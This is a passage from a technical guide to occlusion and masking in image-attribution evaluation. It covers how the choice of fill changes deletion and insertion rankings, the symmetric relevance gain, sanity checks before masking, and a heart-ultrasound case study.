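Gradient-Input therefore performs better with the zero fill, and Saliency performs better with the other two. Picard and colleagues prove the general rule that, with the zero fill, the best order follows the products x_i·w_i. In a linear model, Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE (a method that averages the scores of randomly masked images) all produce this order. These methods are also optimal for insertion.

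For noise, they conclude that Saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, are optimal. Their argument shows that the pixel values no longer matter, because adding noise with an average of a changes the score by a·w_i. However, they use noise between 0 and 1, with an average of +½, so deleting a pixel with a positive weight raises the score. The lowest deletion score then comes from deleting the pixels with the smallest weights first, the reverse of Saliency's order. Saliency's order is optimal when the noise lowers the pixel values on average, as in the table. In either case, the best order with added noise generally differs from the best order with zeros.

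For a linear model and any constant fill r, an occlusion map gives each pixel the value w_i(x_i − r_i), which is how much the score drops when that pixel is replaced by the fill. No map can therefore do better on the test than an occlusion map that uses the test's own fill. With black, the values are 9 and 8, so the first pixel ranks first, but with zeros (grey) they are 3 and 4, so the second does. Both maps are correct, but they compare the image with different fills. A ranking of attribution methods therefore partly reflects how closely each method's built-in comparison matches the test's.

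### Rankings on a real network

Deep networks have no such formula, so Picard and colleagues measured the effect. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods with different fills, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one fill to another. Picard and colleagues warn that someone could choose a fill to make a particular method look good.

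Insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings across eleven fills and 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues trust them less. By their measure of distance from the training images, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. Insertion starts with pure fill, so they suggest it gives higher scores to methods that get the network out of that unfamiliar state sooner. This could keep the ranking stable even if it has little to do with how the network handles ordinary photographs.

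Part of the 80% follows from how the tests work. In insertion, a good map makes the score rise early and stay high while most of the image is still filled, so much of the area under the curve has to come from heavily filled images. In deletion, a good map makes the score drop sharply early, so heavily filled images contribute little. The 80% figure is a reason to distrust insertion scores, but it doesn't show that the rankings are wrong. On a vision transformer, with nine fills, even the insertion rankings shifted slightly, and the deletion rankings were as unstable as on the ResNet-50.

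### Combining both orders of removal

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) offers a way to stabilise the rankings. It illustrates the problem with three attribution methods and two fills. One of the methods is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. One fill takes its content from a random training image, and the other comes from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

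| Fill | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Most important | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Random training image | Least important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Integrated Gradients is either first or last. Changing the fill or the order of removal reverses its position, and changing both restores it.

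Blücher and colleagues compare fills by hiding randomly chosen segments and averaging the probability of the original class as the hidden share grows. A harsh fill gives a low average. On a standard ResNet-50, the average varied most with the fill (an interquartile range of 0.188) and less with the number of segments (0.074) or their shape (0.037). Switching between networks gave a range of 0.055. Blücher and colleagues treat a high average as a sign that the masked images are reliable, but a fill that leaks or regenerates the hidden content would also give a high average.

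This average, R, is also the score of a random map in the removal test, which explains why the two removal orders disagree. If a harsh fill makes R equal to 0.2, even the best map can score at most 0.2 below R when the most important segments are removed first, so the methods' scores lie close together. When the least important segments are removed first, the methods' scores can spread up to 0.8 above R. If a gentle fill makes R equal to 0.8, the two ranges are swapped.

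Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one result from the other:

SRG = LIF − MIF = (LIF − R) + (R − MIF).

SRG stands for symmetric relevance gain. MIF is the area under the curve when the most influential segments are masked first, and LIF is the area when the least influential are masked first. A good map has a low MIF and a high LIF, so a higher SRG is better. R cancels out, as does any effect of the fill that lowers both curves by the same amount. Rong and colleagues had used a less conspicuous fill to make the two orders agree better, whereas SRG is meant to work with any fill.

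Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 ways of hiding segments, but these combine only five kinds of fill with segments of different shapes and sizes. Picard and colleagues computed SRG for twelve attribution methods and ten fills on ResNet50V2 and found that the ranking still depended on the fill. They attribute the difference between the two results to their wider choice of fills, some of which remove more information. Their result is possible because SRG cancels only shifts that are equal in both curves. If a harsh fill flattens one method's curves more than another's, the difference between the methods' scores also changes.

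### Maps trained to do well on the test

Two methods from 2026 optimise the test scores directly. Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce maps with a large area under the insertion curve, leaving the classifier unchanged. *Learn to Rank* (2026) does something similar for both tests and claims to make no heuristic assumptions about the data or the model's behaviour. But its insertion test starts from a blank reference image, and the choice of that image is a heuristic assumption. Training this way can produce maps that show which pixels matter in combination with one fill, and a high score with the same fill would not reveal that dependence.

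Møller and colleagues also report good results on other measures, including a test of whether the map changes when the classifier's weights are randomised. A map should pass that test, but passing doesn't show that the map would look the same with another fill. Checking that would require training the maps with one fill and scoring them with several others.

The deletion and insertion tests also disagree. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested four attribution methods on three networks that label every pixel. They deleted or restored the top 20% of the pixels in the target region, using the mean colour as the fill. A method that hides grid squares and measures the drop in the score did best on deletion, as one might expect, since the deletion test does nearly the same thing. A gradient method with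 broader maps did best on insertion. Sakib and colleagues therefore use insertion as an additional check and don't rank methods by it alone.

A surprising result in such a test doesn't by itself show whether the test or the prediction is wrong. *Attribution Through the Decoder* found that deletion didn't always favour the maps that the paper's theory predicted would be better. Masking artefacts could explain this, but so could interactions between pixels, or a score that barely changes until many pixels are gone. The paper concludes that only cases with an independently known answer could show that the deletion test had failed.

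## Choosing a method and checking it before trusting the result

The right masking method depends on the question, so it helps to write the question down before hiding anything. For example, "Does the owner matter to the 'dog' score?" can mean three things. Measuring what the owner's pixels contributed requires keeping them out from the first layer on. Estimating what the network would predict without access to them requires a generated fill. A single late mask is enough to test whether the later layers use the features at that position.

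The experimenter should also decide in advance which output to record (the predicted class, its probability or its raw score) and how large a change would count as reliance on the hidden region. Otherwise, they may be tempted to pick the output that gives the clearest result.

### Find out how the network was trained

The choice between greyout and layer masking depends on a network's training as well as its architecture, because training on images with grey areas can reverse which method is better. The PyTorch software library supplies two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50, with accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9% on ImageNet. The second set is currently the default, but the documentation warns that this may change between versions, so the same code could later load a different network.

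The newer weights come from a training recipe of the kind described in PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives*. The recipe includes random erasing, which overwrites a random rectangle in about one training image in ten, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another.

Random erasing can use fills other than grey. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) compares four: random values, the ImageNet mean, 0 and 255. In its tests, networks trained with random erasing lost accuracy more slowly as the hidden area grew than networks trained without it. But the hidden areas contained random values, so the networks may not tolerate a flat colour as well.

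If the training settings are unknown, a quick alternative is to hide a random half of the patches in a few hundred photographs, once in grey and once in black, and measure the accuracy each time. If it collapses with both colours, the network probably never learned to cope with patches filled with a single colour.

### Choose the region and its margin

An exact mask can reveal the object's outline, and a larger one hides some of the surroundings. The effect of a margin also depends on whether the mask hides the object or everything around it. Adding a margin to a mask that hides the dog's owner removes part of the dog, while adding one to a window that shows only one organ brings some of the surroundings back.

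*MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) compares tight and loose masks around the lungs. Tight masks consistently lowered performance, and loose masks lowered it less. The paper suggests that tight masks remove context useful for diagnosis. They may also cut off part of the lung where the automatic outline is slightly wrong, which would also lower performance.

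Any single margin is somewhat arbitrary, so it is better to try several. *Mask of truth* (2024) does this with chest X-rays and images of the eye. It hides the lungs or the optic disc in one series, shows only that region in another, and enlarges the mask in steps until it can cover the whole image. If a conclusion holds at only one mask size, it may depend on a thin rim of pixels.

### Match the method to the job

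| Job | Method | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered patches, standard network | Layer masking | Black and grey patches push the prediction towards unrelated classes | Small holes close early, so the network processes much of the hidden area as padded content |
| Scattered patches, network trained with grey patches | Greyout | The network already tolerates grey, and each test takes one ordinary run | The tolerance may not extend to other colours or to object-shaped areas |
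| One object with a telling outline | Layer masking with an exact mask, or a larger rectangle if nothing important is nearby | Padding usually hides the outline better than a flat colour does | Padding can extend a neighbouring object into the gap, and a rectangle hides more than the object |
| Model reachable only through its outputs | Noisy linear fill or neighbour padding, painted onto the image | Neither needs access to the layers | A large hole becomes a smooth patch that may still have the object's outline |
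| Question about later layers | Single-layer masking | It removes the features at a location, including context from elsewhere | The result says little about the pixels underneath |

If a model returns class scores, one can also correct them afterwards. Sridhar and colleagues point out that this requires a collection of scores for intact and masked inputs, which some online services don't provide.

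*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of fill for models accessible only through their outputs. Its method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept such as "smiling". It uses SigLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers, to find 50 images that match the concept and mark the best-matching patches in each, about 7% of the image. It then tries seven fills on those patches, including zeros, white, mean colour, blur and a shift in hue. It keeps the fill for which φ(x) − φ(x̃) is most similar to SigLIP's representation of the concept, where φ(x) is the representation of the intact image and φ(x̃) is that of the masked image.

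This selects the fill that best removes the concept for SigLIP, but the model under test may react to that fill differently. Blur and hue shift also leave some of the hidden content in the picture. And because the fill can change from one image to the next, a difference between two images may come from their fills. Tokas and colleagues report better agreement with reference scores than two older methods, but they made those references by filling the concept's region with zeros. They acknowledge that a bias shared by both procedures could raise the agreement, and they address this with an extra experiment. It is safer to use one fill for all images and a second one as a check.

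### Six checks

The checks need only a modest sample of images and should come before the main experiment. The last column lists methods that fail a check because of how they work, or on which it can't be run.

| Check | Pass | Fail | Decided by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the hidden pixels | The output stays the same, apart from rounding | The output moves | Blur, added noise, hue shift, partly transparent masks and single-layer masking fail |
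| Feed an image made only of fill | No class stands out | One class gets a high probability | Blur fails, because the image is often still recognisable; neighbour padding and layer masking can't take the test |
| Hide regions known to be irrelevant | The prediction holds and the score barely moves | The prediction changes or the score shifts clearly | Layer masking can raise the raw score slightly |
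| Compare class frequencies | The divergence is close to zero | The divergence is well above sampling noise | None |
| Move the mask off the object | The visible object keeps its score, and the mask doesn't suggest its own class | The score falls, or the mask raises the score of the class it is shaped like | None, though flat colours in an exact outline are most at risk |
| Repeat with a second fill | The conclusion stays the same | The conclusion changes | None |

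**Changing the hidden pixels.** This check replaces the pixels under the mask with part of another photograph and runs the network again with the same mask and random seed. The output should stay the same. If it changes when the method is a constant colour or layer masking, a common cause is a resized mask with values between 0 and 1 along its edge. A generated fill passes only if the model that generates it never received the hidden pixels. The check can't detect information leaking through the mask's outline, because a dog-shaped mask keeps its shape whatever pixels are under it.

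One check is to give the network an image made entirely of fill. An ImageNet network should spread its probability over many classes. A network with only two or three classes will nearly always favour one of them, so its output should be compared with its average output on real images. With no visible pixels, neighbour padding has nothing to copy, and the final average in layer masking becomes zero divided by zero.

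**Hiding irrelevant regions.** The shift towards "healthy" in the brain scans of Sridhar and colleagues persisted even when the mask avoided the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. But a region that is irrelevant to a doctor may still matter to the network, and the only way to be sure is to construct the images. Geiger and colleagues did this to test reference images for Integrated Gradients. They implanted a tumour-shaped object in a random half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to tell the halves apart. The same design suits masking because the implant is the only systematic difference between the classes, so hiding anything else should leave the classifier's answer unchanged.

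Layer masking can change a class score even when the hidden cells contributed nothing to it, because it averages over only the visible cells. Suppose 9 of the 49 cells in a ResNet-50's last feature map are hidden, they contributed nothing to "dog", and the other cells stay the same. Layer masking divides the remaining sum by 40 instead of 49, so the part of the score that comes from the features rises by 22.5%. Comparing regions that hide the same number of cells in that map removes this effect.

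Hiding a region known to matter is also a useful check. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes networks that predict measurements of individual brain structures from scans, after a correction meant to make each measurement depend only on its own structure. For the brightness of the left pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, the network explained 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74). With the pallidum masked, it explained almost none. If R² had stayed high, the masking would have been suspect. A generated fill can fail this check by painting the structure back in. But a fill that merely disrupts the network would also lower R², so a method has to pass both versions of the check.

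Moving the mask to an empty part of the same photograph leaves the object in full view, so a lower score means that the fill or its edges interfere with the rest of the image. Moving it to photographs that don't contain the object tests whether the mask's outline alone raises the object's score.

**Using a second fill.** The two fills should have different weaknesses, as grey and a noisy linear fill do. Black and grey are both flat and have the same outline, so their results can match because of those shared flaws. Layer masking has no colour to change, so the second run can use a fill painted onto the image.

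*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) shows how much the second fill can matter. Its method searches for a small set of pixels that preserves a vision transformer's representation of an image when a blurred copy of the image replaces the other pixels. On ten images, the similarity between the masked and intact representations averaged 0.918, where 1 means identical. With the same masks and a grey fill, it was 0.740. The paper attributes the gap to the coarse context that remains in the blur and doesn't consider it a defect of the masks, but the gap does mean that the selected pixels were not enough by themselves.

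### Measuring the shift in class frequencies

Let p_c be the share of intact images that the network assigns to class c, and q_c the share after masking. Sridhar and colleagues measure the shift from the clean to the masked predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c),

which is zero if the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

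Suppose a network calls half of a set of intact scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but calls 80% of the masked scans "healthy". Then

D = 0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats.

The order of p and q matters. Swapping them gives 0.22 nats, so a report should include the formula.

Class entropy needs only the masked predictions, but it can miss a shift when the intact predictions are already unbalanced. If the network labels 80% of the intact scans "healthy" and 80% of the masked ones "tumour", the entropy is 0.50 nats in both cases, while the divergence is 0.83 nats.

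With many classes, the measure needs a large sample. If a class appears among the masked predictions but never among the clean ones, the formula divides by zero, and the usual remedy is to add a small count to every class. Chance also produces some divergence. If 10,000 predictions were drawn at random from fixed frequencies over 1,000 classes, their expected divergence from those frequencies would be about 0.05 nats. Comparing two random halves of the intact images gives a rough estimate of this noise.

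A divergence of zero doesn't prove that masking is harmless. If masking turned every "tumour" prediction into "healthy" and every "healthy" into "tumour", a 50/50 split of predictions would stay 50/50. A high divergence isn't always a fault either, because the masks may hide the evidence the network needs. The measure is therefore most useful when the masks are random or cover regions that don't matter.

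### A heart-ultrasound study in which the mask decided the answer

Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied models that take a 32-frame ultrasound clip and estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. To find out whether the models use the ventricle itself, they tested VideoMAE, a video transformer, and R(2+1)D, a convolutional network for video.

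Experts had traced the ventricle in only two frames of each clip, at the ends of the heart's filling and emptying phases, so the obvious test is to hide it in those frames. For VideoMAE, this changed the estimate by an average of 0.0173 (1.7 percentage points), compared with 0.0182 for hiding an equally large area elsewhere. In 95% of cases, the estimate didn't respond to hiding either the ventricle or the region that an attribution map had marked as important. On this evidence, the model doesn't use the ventricle.

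When Han and Kim hid the ventricle in all 32 frames, VideoMAE's estimate changed twice as much as when they hid the control area, and the share of unresponsive cases fell to 62%. When they masked only two frames, the ventricle was still visible in the other 30. The two-frame test validly checks whether the model needs those two frames, but it can't show whether the model needs the ventricle. Similarly, hiding one of a dog's eyes can't show whether a model needs to see an eye, because the other may still be visible.

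With masking applied throughout the clip, R(2+1)D depended more strongly on the ventricle. Masking the ventricle changed its estimate six times as much as masking the control area, and only 13% of cases were unresponsive. On children's scans, the ratio was 3.4.

Han and Kim rejected a black fill because blood-filled chambers look dark in ultrasound images, so a model could mistake a black patch for part of a chamber. Instead, they filled each hidden pixel with a value drawn at random from the visible tissue outside the ventricle, leaving out nearly black pixels. This keeps the typical brightness but destroys the structure. It also passes the hidden-pixel check, because the sampled values exclude the tracing. The histogram fill that *IBO* (2024) describes for tissue slides is similar but draws from the intensities of the whole image, so the hidden pixels can slightly affect the result.

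To separate the loss of the ventricle from the effect of the fill, Han and Kim calculated

u = |E_ventricle − E₀| − |E_control − E₀|,

where E₀ is the estimate for the intact clip and the other two are the estimates with each area hidden. This control is useful but imperfect. The ventricle is one compact block, whereas the control cells were drawn at random from the rest of the grid and may have been scattered. If scattered cells disturb these models more, as they do a ResNet-50, the calculation understates how much the models use the ventricle.

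The mask also extended past the edge of the ventricle. It was built on a 7×7 grid of cells, each 16 pixels wide, and a cell counted as ventricle if more than 20% of it lay inside the tracing. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the heart muscle around the chamber.

Because the fill is random, Han and Kim repeated the experiment in two independent batches of three draws per case. If A and B are the batch averages, the reliability is

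λ = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B) / 2),

which is 1 if both batches give the same values. They obtained 0.90 to 0.98, so random variation in the fill can't explain much of the result. A systematic bias could, because it would appear in both batches. Han and Kim also note that their fill tests only the ventricle's structure. A model that relied on the position of the dark chamber, or got the same information from the surrounding muscle, would appear not to use the ventricle.

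### When black is a meaningful value

A black fill can match a sign of disease, as in the pressure recordings of Geiger and colleagues. A fill can also create a sign of disease by erasing part of the image. In chest X-rays, a missing lung boundary can be a sign of a collapsed lung, so a fill that erases the boundary of a healthy lung may add evidence of disease.

Switching from black to white doesn't solve the problem. Geiger and colleagues compared all-black and all-white reference images for Integrated Gradients by the share of attribution that fell outside the diseased area, where lower is better. White did slightly better on chest X-rays (90% against 92% for black), slightly worse on pressure recordings (88% against 85%) and much worse on brain scans (84% against 65%). Reference images aren't masks, but the effect of a fill also depends on its contrast with the pixels it replaces, so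 a colour that works for one kind of scan needs checking again on another.

The same study used deletion tests with three fills: the image's average value, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and each pixel's average across the healthy training images. The last is the most sensible medically, though it probably works best when the scans are well aligned. The results changed with the fill, and Geiger and colleagues found no clear criterion for choosing one. They also tested a map with all attribution outside the diseased area removed. Deleting pixels in order of their attribution in that map should have lowered the classifier's confidence quickly, but it didn't do so consistently. The classifier may have used other parts of the image, or the fill may have disrupted it. They couldn't tell which, so they decided not to use these tests as evidence that the attributions were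 medically meaningful. That is a reasonable decision when the checks fail and no better fill is available.

### Report the fill and the mask

Readers need more than "we masked the object" to repeat an experiment. A report should name the exact set of weights and give the fill as the values that entered the first layer, after normalisation. For a blur, it should include the width and the size of the averaging window. For a late mask, it should name the layer and the rule for shrinking the mask. It should also say where the mask came from, how wide the margin was and what share of the image was hidden.

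Han and Kim recommend reporting the effects of the control area and the region of interest side by side, along with the number of frames masked and the reliability across repeated draws. For still images, the number of random fills per image serves the same purpose as their repeated batches.

Every fill the experimenter tried belongs in the report, including those that gave an inconvenient answer. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows, across several datasets and models, that seemingly innocent changes in settings can strongly alter how explanation methods score. The paper treats this as a way to manipulate an evaluation on purpose and proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one. An experimenter can also skew a result by accident, by trying several fills and reporting only the one that gives the most convincing map.
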